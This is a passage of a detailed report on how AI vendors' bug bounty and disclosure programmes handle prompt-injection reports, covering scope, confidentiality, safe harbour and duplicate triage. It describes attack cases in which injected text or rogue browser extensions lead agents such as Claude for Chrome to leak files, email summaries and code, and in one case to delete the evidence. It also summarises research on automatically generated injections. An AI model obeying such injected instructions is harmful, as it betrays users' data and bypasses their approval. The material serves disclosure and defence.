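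An indirect prompt injection that harms a victim can qualify under the rules of all these vendors except GitHub. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples. In one, injected text makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, it makes an assistant summarise somebody's email and send the summary to the attacker.

Anthropic's rules are the most open to dispute because they separate flaws in code from problems with the model's responses, and an injection usually involves both. A researcher known as Wunderwuzzi found that injected instructions could make Claude collect a user's private data and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic first classified the report as a model safety issue and later acknowledged that such leaks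 were in scope. The later position seems right, since the data left through an ordinary file-upload function that Anthropic could restrict.

Whether something counts as a flaw can also depend on which permissions the user has switched on. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which it edits files without asking. If it changes a file in that mode and other software then runs the file, Anthropic holds the user responsible and does not accept a report.

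OpenAI's safety and security teams may move a report between their two programmes, so choosing the wrong one matters little. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the safety bounty covers the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex, and flaws in connectors, the components that link ChatGPT to other services. The safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible flaw, and the report must recommend a fix.

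At Microsoft, the bounty depends on the version of Copilot. The consumer programme covers Copilot when tested from a personal account. The workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had its own bounty of up to $30,000, but only from 17 February to 18 March 2026 and only for participants in a hacking event. That bounty excluded agents that a customer had built insecurely, so a flaw in one of those should go to the customer. Outside the event, a flaw in the workplace version may earn Microsoft's standard award of $5,000 for a complete report of a critical flaw.

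GitHub has been more flexible in practice than its 2025 rules suggest. It paid $500 for a report that its Copilot agent could leak secrets. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes this report and two others about similar agents.

These rules change often, so researchers should save a copy of the policy on the day they file. Anthropic judges a report under the policy in force when it received the report, and the saved copy shows what that policy said.

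### Response times and confidentiality

Piao and colleagues found that 65% of policies that mentioned AI made some commitment about response times, compared with 31% of policies that didn't mention it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. OpenAI (2025) aims to do the same for security flaws. Microsoft sends a confirmation email and says its initial review typically takes two weeks, but it guarantees no response time. An acknowledgement only means the report has arrived, and none of the three companies promises to fix a flaw by a particular date.

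All three want the report kept secret in the meantime, on different terms:

- Anthropic asks researchers to tell neither the public nor a third party about the flaw until it has confirmed in writing that they may.
- OpenAI asks for secrecy until it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation", and then works out a publication date with the researcher.
- Microsoft requires secrecy until it has fixed the flaw, and asks researchers to withhold attack code and other details that would help attackers for another 30 days. The rule also covers papers under review and conference submissions. Anyone who imposes a deadline for the fix loses the bounty.

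OpenAI's wording suits prompt injection best, because a vendor can reach a sufficient mitigation without ever removing the root cause. Under Microsoft's rule, the company and the researcher may disagree about whether a partial fix starts the 30 days. Anthropic's rule has no end date, although the company says it supports researchers' right to publish. An academic with a conference deadline should tell the vendor about it before filing a report.

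Anthropic's invitation-only bounty for model safety requires a non-disclosure agreement, according to the company's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Anyone who mainly wants to publish should read that agreement before joining.

### What safe harbour protects

Testing a product for flaws can break its terms of service and, in some countries, computer-crime law. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. This is probably because companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more likely both to mention AI and to offer a safe harbour.

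Microsoft promises to treat research within its rules as authorised under the main US computer-crime law, and not to sue or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations. Microsoft alone decides what counts as good faith, though it gives weight to whether the researcher asked beforehand. Anthropic also reserves that decision for itself.

Neither company can make this promise for other companies whose services a test involves. If another company takes action against a researcher who followed the rules, Microsoft will make it known that the researcher complied, but it won't pay for a defence.

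Researchers can also lose this protection by making threats. Anthropic covers only unconditional reports, so a researcher who says "pay me or I publish" would lose it. Telling a vendor about plans to publish is different from making a threat, and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, asked researchers to include such plans in their reports. Microsoft likewise bans threats but exempts publication that follows its coordinated-disclosure policy.

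Research on model behaviour can be protected even when the flaws it finds are out of scope for payment, so it helps to check a vendor's payment and protection terms separately. In a 2024 version of its security bounty, for example, OpenAI did not accept jailbreaks but still extended safe harbour to people who studied them.

### When the model, agent and connector have different makers

Suppose a small company sells the mail assistant from the contract example. It runs on another company's model and reaches the mailbox through a connector from a third. Each of the three companies can repair a different part of the attack:

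- If the connector passes the email to the model as though the user had typed it, its maker has to correct that.
- If the assistant sends documents to new addresses without asking, the company that sells the assistant can add an approval step.
- The model's developer can train the model to resist such text, but that takes longer and only lowers the odds.

The company that sells the assistant should usually get the full report first, because it controls what the assistant may do. A report sent only to the model's developer might be treated as a complaint about model behaviour while the assistant keeps leaking documents. If a connector's code is at fault, its maker should get a separate report the same day. At the time of ShadowPrompt, Anthropic's policy excluded systems run by contractors, even under an Anthropic domain, so the Arkose puzzle on claude.ai needed a separate report.

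Microsoft's Copilot programme refers flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but OpenAI's safety bounty focuses on OpenAI's own products. If a researcher shows only that an OpenAI model follows hostile text inside Copilot, both programmes might decline to pay. The researcher has a better case with evidence that Copilot gave the model too much access or failed to check where the model sent data.

Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use and where to report its flaws. Without that information, a researcher may not know whose model a product uses. The researcher can ask the product's vendor to pass the report on, and should ask the vendor to confirm that it has.

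### When the same attack works on several products

An attack that works on one agent may also work on competing agents. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asked for a separate report to each affected organisation, and Anthropic says in its current bounty rules that it will never restrict reports of similar flaws to other companies. Separate reports make sense because each product has its own permissions and needs its own evidence. Each report should mention that other products are affected, because one vendor's fix or announcement could alert attackers while the others are still exposed.

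Microsoft's terms make this harder by forbidding researchers to disclose a bounty submission to third parties before the fix. When a flaw in another company's software affects a Microsoft service, Microsoft pays only if the researcher has not reported it to that company and that company's own bounty does not cover it. This discourages researchers from telling the other company, even though it may be the only one able to fix the flaw. Microsoft may pass the technical content to the other company, but only after telling the researcher and getting that company's written promise not to take legal action.

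A researcher in this position should ask Microsoft in writing how it wants to involve the other vendor. If that would take too long, the researcher can opt out of the bounty programme by email. Opting out forfeits the bounty and presumably removes the conditions that apply only to bounty submissions, but Microsoft would still expect coordinated disclosure.

Anthropic argued in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that model developers need a process for telling one another about significant risks, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share this information.

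### Bringing in CERT/CC

CERT/CC can act as a coordinator between researchers and vendors. It looks for the right contact at each company, passes on the technical details and tries to get the parties to agree on when to publish. Researchers can also turn to it when a vendor has no reporting channel. It can't compel a company to fix anything, but a message from an established coordinator may get more attention than one from a stranger.

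CERT/CC's form accepts reports about any company's systems and lets the reporter remain anonymous. It has 23 to 29 fields, 13 of them compulsory, so it takes longer to complete than OpenAI's seven-field form on Bugcrowd. CERT/CC can later publish a vulnerability note, a public description of the flaw that security software can read. Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers knew of CERT/CC or similar bodies.

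Another option is 0DIN, a Mozilla bounty programme that accepts reports of flaws in many companies' AI products and coordinates with the vendors. Under 0DIN's *Program Scope*, an attack on an application counts as prompt injection only if it causes an unauthorised action, such as reading data or running code. If the attack affects only the model's output, 0DIN classes it separately as a jailbreak.

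### FLARE-AI: one report for several recipients

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Longpre and colleagues presented FLARE-AI, which they designed to save researchers from filling in one form after another. They began by comparing 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Some of the security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

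Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's form, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Anonymity can rule out a bounty. Microsoft, for example, needs a tax form before it pays. Nine systems offered a route to public disclosure, and eight had some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations, though having a process doesn't mean that a competitor with the same flaw will hear about it.

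The experts wanted different things from a form. Researchers asked for a short one, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. FLARE-AI has six compulsory fields and up to 30 in total, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports of such material go to specialised authorities instead, because merely possessing or sending the evidence may be illegal.
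2. The form shows the fields that fit those answers. For a prompt injection that has not yet harmed anyone, it asks about the attacker as well as the affected system.
3. FLARE-AI produces a structured file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the systems the researcher has named.
4. The researcher either downloads the file and sends it privately, or selects recipients and lets FLARE-AI deliver it through their software interfaces or official email addresses. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

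A tool that generates one report for several vendors could save a lot of typing, but it doesn't replace the vendors' own rules. Microsoft requires researchers to use its designated channels, so anyone who wants a bounty should still file there. Sending the full details to several companies at once could also break Microsoft's confidentiality terms. It is probably safest to download the report, adapt it for each vendor, and wait until publication to submit it to public databases.

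Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination. They consulted mostly North American and European organisations, and they acknowledge that some recipients will need to ask follow-up questions. They also leave flaws that spread from a model into the products built on it for future work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a mail assistant with three makers still has to work out which of them to tell.

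## How vendors decide that a report is a duplicate

When a vendor receives a working attack on its mail assistant, it has to find out whether it has seen the flaw before. This can be hard because attacks with different wording that come in through different features can exploit the same missing check.

### The first valid report counts

Bug bounties normally pay only the first person to report a flaw. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* also require that the vendor didn't already know about the issue and that the issue leads to a change in code or configuration. Microsoft awards the bounty to the first eligible submission, so an early report that doesn't qualify presumably doesn't prevent a later, complete one from earning it.

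Policies differ on flaws that the vendor's own staff found first. Under Bugcrowd's terms, a researcher who reports such a flaw earns nothing, and HackerOne also counts the report as a duplicate. But at Microsoft, the first outside reporter can still receive the bounty if the company's engineers know about the flaw but have not yet released a fix.

Microsoft's rule suits prompt injection better because every company that sells an AI agent knows in general that outside text can mislead the model. Under the stricter rule, it could cite that knowledge against almost any report. Bugcrowd offers some protection by requiring a vendor that calls a submission a duplicate of an issue tracked elsewhere to supply a record of that issue for comparison.

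A vendor can accept a report and later call it a duplicate. At Google, the panel that decides on rewards may mark a report as a duplicate even after a security engineer has accepted it and filed a bug with the product team. The panel usually takes two to three weeks. HackerOne also lets vendors relabel a report after triage, though it describes such cases as rare.

### What the later reporter may see

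According to HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports*, a vendor can add the second researcher to the original report, which lets them read it and join the discussion, or just give them the original report's number. A researcher who gets only the number knows that an earlier report exists but can't tell whether it describes the same flaw.

Bugcrowd requires the vendor to identify the submission that the new one duplicates. Cantina, another platform for security reports, never shows the original to the later reporter. According to Rao, in *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree*, Cantina will reconsider if the researcher provides new proof, such as a different root cause, a different attack path or technical detail missing from the original. Without access to the original, the researcher has to guess what it lacks.

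Vendors have reasons to keep the original report private. It may contain another researcher's unpublished methods, and somebody could file a vague report just to see a detailed one. A vendor can avoid both problems by telling the later reporter the date of the original report, the component it concerns and the change that should fix the flaw.

### Duplicates, known issues and accepted risks

Duplication is only one reason a vendor may give for turning down a correct report. The vendor may also have found the flaw itself, or it may agree that the attack works but accept the risk. HackerOne's "informative" label covers both accepted risks and known issues already listed on the programme's page. Some vendors use more specific labels, such as the one in Salesforce's *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report* for behaviour that is "working as documented".

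| Vendor's answer | Payment | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Usually none, though Microsoft may pay for new information | Depends on what happens to the original report |
| Known issue that the vendor has not published | None under Bugcrowd's standard terms; Microsoft pays the first outside reporter if no fix is out | May or may not be planned |
| Known issue that the vendor has published | Usually none | May or may not be planned |
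| Informative | Usually none | The vendor sees no need for action |
| Accepted risk | Usually none | The vendor has decided against it |

A vendor can rate a flaw as severe and still accept the risk of leaving it unfixed. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* separate the severity rating from the decision whether to fix a flaw, though they do so in a rule about a different kind of flaw.

The first thing to ask about a duplicate is what state the original report is in, because the label alone doesn't show whether a fix is coming. On Bugcrowd, a duplicate takes on the state of the original. If the original is unresolved, the flaw is waiting for a repair, and if it is informational, nobody plans to repair it. HackerOne similarly uses the original's state to adjust the later reporter's reputation. The reporter gains two points if the original was resolved, gains none if it was informative,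 and loses five if it was not applicable.

The label also affects publication. Under the default in HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* (updated July 2026), a resolved report becomes public within 30 days of a request if neither side objects. A duplicate or informative report becomes public only if both sides agree. On Bugcrowd, a programme's disclosure policy also covers duplicates and rejected submissions, and the vendor must consent to publication unless the programme states otherwise.

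binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026) argued in May that these rules let a vendor suppress a report by dismissing it. HackerOne has a last resort for researchers whose requests to publish go unanswered for 180 days, and binreaper suspected that it didn't apply to informative reports. The July text does not restrict it to resolved reports. However, it only helps against a vendor that stays silent, and a programme's own policy can override it. A vendor that answers "no" can still keep an informative report private indefinitely, so most of binreaper's complaint stands. Secrecy makes sense while engineers are working on a fix for the original report, but much less sense once the vendor has decided not to make one.

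### When several reports share a root cause

Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* has a slogan for deciding whether two reports are the same: "touch the code (or make a change), pay the bug". If the second report requires a change of its own, it is a separate flaw, however similar it looks. Bugcrowd works through three examples from ordinary web security:

- Someone finds ten SQL injections in different parts of an application. These are usually ten flaws, because repairing one leaves the other nine open.
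- Someone finds fifteen pages that run an outsider's script, and each page receives it through one of three parameters. If the pages share the code that handles each parameter, there are three flaws.
- Someone finds fifty pages with no protection against forged requests. If the application has no such protection anywhere, one change may add it to every page, so Bugcrowd pays for the first report and treats the rest as duplicates. If 45 of the pages had protection and five lacked it, those five would be separate flaws.

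Intigriti gives its customers nearly the same advice. In *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, Anderson tells them to check whether the reports share a root cause in the code and, when in doubt, to ask whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the flaw in the second.

HackerOne's standards recommend that vendors pay in full for roughly the first three reports that reveal a widespread problem. After that, a vendor may treat reports covered by the same fix as duplicates or pay a reduced reward. A later report can still earn the full amount if it requires a significantly different fix or shows that the problem extends to a separate product line. In HackerOne's example, a small web application receives seven reports of one access-control flaw, and the vendor pays in full for three and adds a single bonus for the other four. Vendors can opt out of these standards,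 so the rules that apply are those on the programme's own page.

### Five reports on one email assistant

Suppose a vendor sells an assistant that reads a user's email and calendar, displays images and link previews, and can send mail. Five researchers file these invented reports, in this order:

- A: A hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant put private data into the address of an image. When the assistant loads the image, the data reaches the attacker's server.
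- B: The same attack works with a differently worded instruction.
- C: An instruction in a calendar invitation leaks data through an image.
- D: An instruction in an email leaks data through a link preview.
- E: An instruction in an email makes the assistant mail the data to the attacker.

The number of flaws depends on what the vendor compares:

| Test of sameness | Flaws | How the reports group |
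|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 5 | Each report on its own |
| Entry point | 2 | Email: A, B, D, E. Calendar: C |
| Component to repair | 3 | Image loading: A, B, C. Link previews: D. Sending mail: E |
| Broadest root cause, "the model obeys untrusted text" | 1 | All five together |

Vendors can easily compare the wording of reports, but this would reward anyone who paraphrases an earlier one. If a vendor paid in full for a paraphrased report, it would soon receive many more like it.

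Comparing entry points would misclassify both E and C. E would count as a duplicate of A because both start with an email, although blocking images does not stop the assistant from sending mail. C would count as new, although the repair for A also stops it. The entry point needs its own repair only when outsiders should never have been able to write there, as with the message channel in ShadowPrompt.

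All five attacks share the broadest root cause, which is that the model follows a stranger's instructions. But no single change removes that weakness, so a vendor that grouped the reports this way would be grouping them under a fix that doesn't exist. By that standard, OpenAI could have closed every prompt-injection report since May 2022 as a duplicate of Preamble's. Anderson's advice to look for the root cause "in the code" helps the vendor find something an engineer can change.

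Grouping by component works best, and it usually agrees with the test of whether one fix closes both reports. But the one-fix test has a complication of its own, because the vendor can choose among several fixes:

| Change the vendor makes | Reports it closes |
|---|---|
| A filter that recognises the exact wording of A | A |
| A block on images from unapproved addresses | A, B, C |
| One address check for both images and link previews | A, B, C, D |
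| User approval before the assistant sends mail | E |
| Further training of the model | None for certain, though all five attacks may succeed less often |

The link-preview report, D, is therefore a duplicate of A if the vendor builds the shared address check, but describes a separate flaw if the vendor blocks only images. Triage often happens before engineers have chosen between these fixes. The vendor could honestly tell D's reporter that it expects the shared check to close both reports and will retest the link preview once the check is in place. If the preview still leaks, D was not a duplicate. Bugcrowd likewise counts any place that the common fix for a widespread flaw doesn't cover as a new flaw.

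A vendor that plans only to train the model further can't use this test to call D a duplicate, because it has no fix that closes either report. It may still accept the risk, but then it should tell both researchers.

A duplicate can also be useful to the vendor. If the vendor was planning to filter out the wording of A, B shows that the filter won't work and saves the engineers wasted effort. Microsoft pays separately for new information in a duplicate, which seems fair, and HackerOne recommends a full bounty when a later report changes the fix.

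### When attack A works again after a patch

Suppose the vendor closes A as resolved, and six weeks later the original email leaks data again. Neither Bugcrowd nor HackerOne would treat a new report of the leak as a duplicate. Bugcrowd forbids vendors to mark a submission as a duplicate of one that is already resolved, and considers the new submission eligible for a reward. HackerOne requires a new report that cites the old one's number, and under its platform standards vendors should treat a bypass of the fix for a resolved report as a new vulnerability.

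The researcher should still try to find out why the attack works again. An update may have accidentally removed the address check, in which case the vendor only needs to restore it. If the check is there but the attacker's address gets past it, the vendor needs to repair it. The vendor may also have never added a check and only trained the model or filtered the text.

HackerOne gives an example in which the vendor's response closely resembles a text filter. A researcher reports that a web page runs an outsider's script. The vendor adds a firewall rule to block the reported text and marks the report as resolved without repairing the page. The researcher then gets a different text past the rule. HackerOne expects the vendor to pay the same bounty again and repair the page. Bugcrowd also bases rewards on the repair needed in the underlying code, because it expects any blocking rule to let an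 attack through eventually.

Under these rules, the reworded attack B can change status. While A is open, B is a duplicate. If the vendor filters out the wording of A and declares A resolved, B becomes a new flaw as soon as somebody shows that it still works. This change is fair because the vendor has told everyone that the leak is closed.

It also gives a researcher who knows both wordings a reason to hold B back and collect a second bounty. HackerOne forbids this stockpiling and asks researchers to put what they know in the first report. In return, it suggests that vendors consider paying a bonus for the additional bypasses.

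An old attack can seem to return by chance. If further training has only made the attack succeed less often, a few retests may all fail, and the vendor may close the report in good faith. If the attack succeeds six weeks later, that doesn't show that anything has changed since the retests. The reporter should explain this in the new report and ask whether the vendor changed any component other than the model.

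All of this applies only if the vendor marked report A as resolved. If it closed A as informative, it never promised a fix, and another report of the same attack adds only evidence that people keep finding it.

### PIPETTE: thousands of attacks, few techniques

Vendors suspect that a large set of successful injections may be mostly repeats, and one experiment gives this suspicion some support. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared two programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that learn by trial and reward to write prompt injections. The target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model working as an agent on 560 simulated tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

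He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's. They tested each copy against three kinds of attack that had not appeared in its training, and recorded the highest success rate among the three. When they used reinforcement learning, the copy trained on more attacks was weaker. Attacks on it succeeded up to 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

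This is probably because PISmith kept reusing a few strategies, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already complete. To check, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They condensed the descriptions into a set of recurring strategies and scored, from 0 to 1, how well that set explained attacks from outside the collection. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first two of nine rounds, even though the method kept collecting successful attacks.

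They also built their own generator and rewarded it for finding new strategies. Its score reached about 0.60, and a model trained on its attacks in the same way had a worst rate of 20%. Its collection of 8,299 attacks was also the largest, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

The final test used only 40 tasks, so the rates of 47.5% and 27.5% represent 19 and 11 successes. Their 95% Wilson intervals, 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%, overlap. He and colleagues made the same comparison in three other settings, using a second model and another training method. PISmith's collection did worse in two of them, by one task and two tasks, and better in the third, by one task. The argument about numbers therefore rests mostly on one large difference, although the strategy scores also support it.

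Many prompt-injection techniques exist. *AutoPI* (2026) generates attacks from a catalogue of 132 sub-techniques, 78 of which appeared in at least one successful attack. Some of the other 54 might also have worked, because the search stopped at the first success.

*PIPETTE* is of limited use to a vendor's triage team. In the study, a "strategy" is a way of persuading the model, regardless of where the data leaves the product. Reports A and E could use the same strategy and still need two repairs, one to image loading and the other to sending mail. He and colleagues also didn't examine reports from human researchers or any vendor's decisions, so their numbers can't show what share of real reports are duplicates.

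The study supports refusing a full bounty for B if only the wording is new. If B persuades the model in a way the vendor hasn't seen, it may be useful for training, and a partial payment would make sense.

### Why vendors need the label and critics distrust it

Some security teams receive more reports than they can read. The Node.js project, which maintains a widely used open-source system for running JavaScript, said in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) that it had received more low-quality reports over the holidays than its team could handle. It began to require that researchers have a minimum HackerOne score, which is based on their past reports. Since February 2026, newcomers without a score have had to contact the team through a Slack channel instead. The software company GitLab's public triage handbook, *HackerOne Process*, assigns reports of medium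 and low severity to automation. GitLab's engineers work through the rest by severity and close duplicates as they go.

Matching reports takes work too. HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* points out that one researcher may send a single sentence and another a video with a multi-step demonstration. HackerOne offers triage as a service, so it has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty, but comparing A with C from two such reports probably is difficult.

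Many people may find the same weakness independently. CERT/CC cites an estimate that people rediscovered 22% of Android vulnerabilities per year in 2015 and 2016. The rate for prompt injection could well be higher, since testing an agent takes little more than the ability to write a sentence. If a vendor paid every finder in full, a researcher could multiply the payout by asking friends to submit the same report.

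Brown and Jaycox (2024) explained in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that Google left jailbreaks out of its bounty partly because it found them hard to tell apart under its rule that the "first reporter wins". They added that a model might have an infinite number of them. Excluding jailbreaks is more honest than accepting the reports and then closing nearly all of them as duplicates, because researchers know before they start that jailbreaks don't qualify.

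Critics answer that the duplicate label is hard to check. If the vendor keeps the original report private, the researcher has to trust its decision, even though the vendor saves money by calling the new report a duplicate and, on HackerOne, also gains a veto over publication. The problem is worse when the vendor defines the root cause broadly, because the definition can cover findings that nobody has made yet. Researchers have run into these problems with two reports on Claude for Chrome that Anthropic closed under earlier ones and with a leak that GitHub called a "known issue".

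The critics' argument about incentives is not evidence of how often vendors misuse the duplicate label. It is still a good reason to expect a vendor to name the component and the planned change, which its triage team needs to know anyway to make a sound decision.

Duplicates also matter to people who use the product, because if several researchers found a flaw independently, attackers may have found it too. CERT/CC considers it reasonable to publish sooner in that case, possibly at once. It warns that the reports have to be independent. Reports from two researchers who read the same blog post or ran the same AI tool are weak evidence that a flaw is easy to find. HackerOne's default rule instead makes a second report of a flaw harder to publish than a first report that the vendor has resolved.

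### Google's published known issues for Antigravity

A vendor can prevent some disputes by disclosing which issues it already knows about. Bugcrowd's *Enabling and Sharing Known Issues* describes a setting that shows researchers how many known issues a product has, sorted by type. The setting is off by default. A count would not help much with prompt injection, because a researcher who sees "three known issues" still can't tell whether they concern images, link previews or outgoing mail.

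Google released Antigravity, a coding agent, in November 2025. Within about a week, Johann Rehberger's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published on Embrace The Red, described five flaws in it. Antigravity is based on licensed code from Windsurf, an older coding agent, and Rehberger had reported several of the flaws to Windsurf in May. Google began to list Antigravity's known issues publicly after researchers started sending it reports. Willison (2025), in *25th November 2025*, noted that the list included data leaks and code execution through prompt injection, that Google was working on fixes, and that neither earned a bounty.

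The list was useful notice for anyone who started testing later, but it came too late for the first researchers, and it can't by itself show that Google knew of a flaw before they reported it. A category such as "data leaks" is also very broad. Rehberger showed one leak through a tool that opens web addresses and another through images, while PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* described one through a separate agent that controls a browser. A vendor that grouped reports by component would probably count these as three flaws.

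The page had at least one clear exception. ndevtk's *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (2026) quotes Google asking for a report if the agent runs code while automatic command execution is off. The exception makes sense because a user who has turned off automatic execution has set a limit that the product is supposed to enforce.

A later case suggests that Google did not use the list to reject every report involving prompt injection. On 6 January 2026, Pillar Security reported that an injection could run code even in Antigravity's Secure Mode. CyberScoop quotes Pillar researcher Dan Lisichkin as saying that the attack used a call that Secure Mode "simply never sees". Google patched the flaw on 28 February and paid a bounty. Code execution through prompt injection had been on the list since November, but the missing check in Secure Mode was a new defect that needed its own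 fix.

According to Lumia Security's *The Space Race*, Google also rejected one of the firm's Antigravity findings because the attack required access to the victim's own computer, rather than because the issue was already known.

ndevtk was still citing the known-issues page in March 2026. Its status since then is unconfirmed, and Google may have fixed or removed some entries, so a researcher with a new Antigravity finding should check the live page before filing. Lists of this kind would settle more disputes if each entry had a date and named the component at fault. A researcher could then see whether the vendor had listed the flaw before the report arrived, and whether a leak through images was already on the list or only a leak through the browser.

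## Two reports on Claude for Chrome that were closed under earlier ones

In spring 2026, Anthropic closed reports from two security firms, LayerX and Manifold Security, citing earlier reports. Both firms had tested Claude for Chrome, the browser extension in which Koi had found the ShadowPrompt flaws the previous December. Outsiders can't see Anthropic's internal tickets, but anyone can download the extension and read its code, so the two firms could check whether later releases contained the fix Anthropic had described.

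### How another extension could give Claude orders

Since the ShadowPrompt repair, Claude for Chrome had accepted messages only from the exact claude.ai address. That check establishes which page a message comes from, but not which code on the page sent it. Chrome allows other extensions to insert scripts into web pages, as ad blockers do. If a rogue extension inserted a script into claude.ai, the Claude extension treated the script's messages as Anthropic's own. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* describes this as trusting the origin of a command without considering the context in which the code runs. Anthropic had drawn the trust boundary around the whole page, so scripts from other extensions counted as code allowed to command the Claude extension.

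As in ShadowPrompt, the defect was in the extension's code, which let an attacker send the agent requests as if they came from the user. Manifold's attacks worked whether the user had selected Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet or Fable model, so training a more resistant model would probably not have helped.

Manifold classifies its main attack as indirect prompt injection. The term fits only loosely, since the attacker could only choose among prompts that Anthropic had written. The classification shouldn't affect whether the report qualifies for Anthropic's bounty, because the bounty covers flaws in Anthropic's own code.

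### ClaudeBleed and the May release

LayerX reported the flaw it calls ClaudeBleed on 27 April, five days after the release of version 1.0.69. Its researchers had built an extension that declared no special permissions but could send Claude any prompt. In their demonstrations, Claude shared a restricted Google Drive file with an outsider and took source code from a private GitHub repository. It also summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the extension could give that confirmation itself.

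Anthropic replied the next day that the report was "a duplicate of a prior report tracking the same issue". It added that "a fix that removes the affected message handler has been merged", meaning that engineers had already added the fix to the extension's code. A message handler is the code that receives a message and acts on it.

Version 1.0.70 followed on 6 May, and LayerX found that the handler was still there. Anthropic had instead added a step requiring the user's approval in the side panel before Claude opened a page, clicked on something or summarised content. This was an improvement, because the panel runs separately from web pages and another extension can't press its buttons.

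LayerX still found two ways round it. The original attack worked as before for users who had switched on Claude for Chrome's "Act without asking" mode. For users in the default mode, "Ask before acting", a rogue extension could open a separate panel that behaved as if approvals were off. CSO Online's *Claude in Chrome is taking orders from the wrong extensions* (2026) covered the findings on 8 May. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other plugin to hijack victims’*.

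LayerX summarises Anthropic's reply as a promise to fix the flaw in the next version. But in the reply LayerX quotes, Anthropic promised the fix only for "an upcoming extension release", so it had not yet broken its promise when it released 1.0.70 without the fix. Anthropic made a further change that month. The Hacker News reports that it stopped claude.ai from passing free text to the extension and limited outside callers to nine tasks with fixed wording. LayerX could still send its own prompts to 1.0.70, and Manifold found the task list in 1.0.72, so Anthropic probably added the restriction in one of the two releases after 1.0.70. Anthropic may have delivered much of the promised protection a little late and in a different form.

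### Manifold's forged click and permission flaw

Three of the nine tasks were practice exercises for new users. Three used the DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow websites. The remaining three worked on the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments. A user started a task by clicking a button on claude.ai.

Browsers mark each click as coming from a person or a script. Manifold found that the Claude extension never checked this mark, so any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could fake a click and start one of the tasks. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the May change limited the requests Claude could be given but didn't restrict who could make them.

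In the default mode, a forged click only loaded the task into the side panel. Claude could not read the user's mail until the user clicked to approve. The attacker couldn't give that approval, but the request looked like an ordinary one from Claude, so a careless user might approve it. With "Act without asking" switched on, the task ran at once.

Manifold rated the forged click 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 with approvals off on CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10. The 9.6 seems too high, because neither TechRadar nor The Hacker News describes a way for the contents of the mailbox to reach the attacker, as happened in ClaudeBleed. Manifold did show that an attacker could make Claude act. According to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*, one of the tasks has Claude look through Gmail for promotional messages and click their unsubscribe links. Users wouldn't want an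 attacker to start that task, and the Salesforce task could change business records.

Manifold's other finding was that the side panel, when it started, read a setting in its own web address that could turn off all approvals. A red banner warned the user, but only after Claude had begun working in that mode. Manifold knew of no way for an outsider to change the setting, but argued that a future bug might provide one and that the panel should always start in a mode that asks for approval.

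The firm reported both flaws on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day. Anthropic later closed the forged-click report because the ClaudeBleed report already covered the underlying problem and, in Anthropic's words as quoted by The Hacker News, "remains open pending a complete fix". It closed the permission report as informative, saying that only the extension itself used the setting, for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended.

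Anthropic marked the covering report as resolved before 9 June, yet the forged click still worked. On 7 July Manifold examined version 1.0.80, eight releases after the one it had reported, and found that the relevant code was identical, byte for byte. The Hacker News checked the 90 JavaScript files in the same version and confirmed both findings. As of 14 July, the site had found no public response from Anthropic to Manifold's findings, no security advisory and no CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track a vulnerability.

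### Applying the tests of sameness

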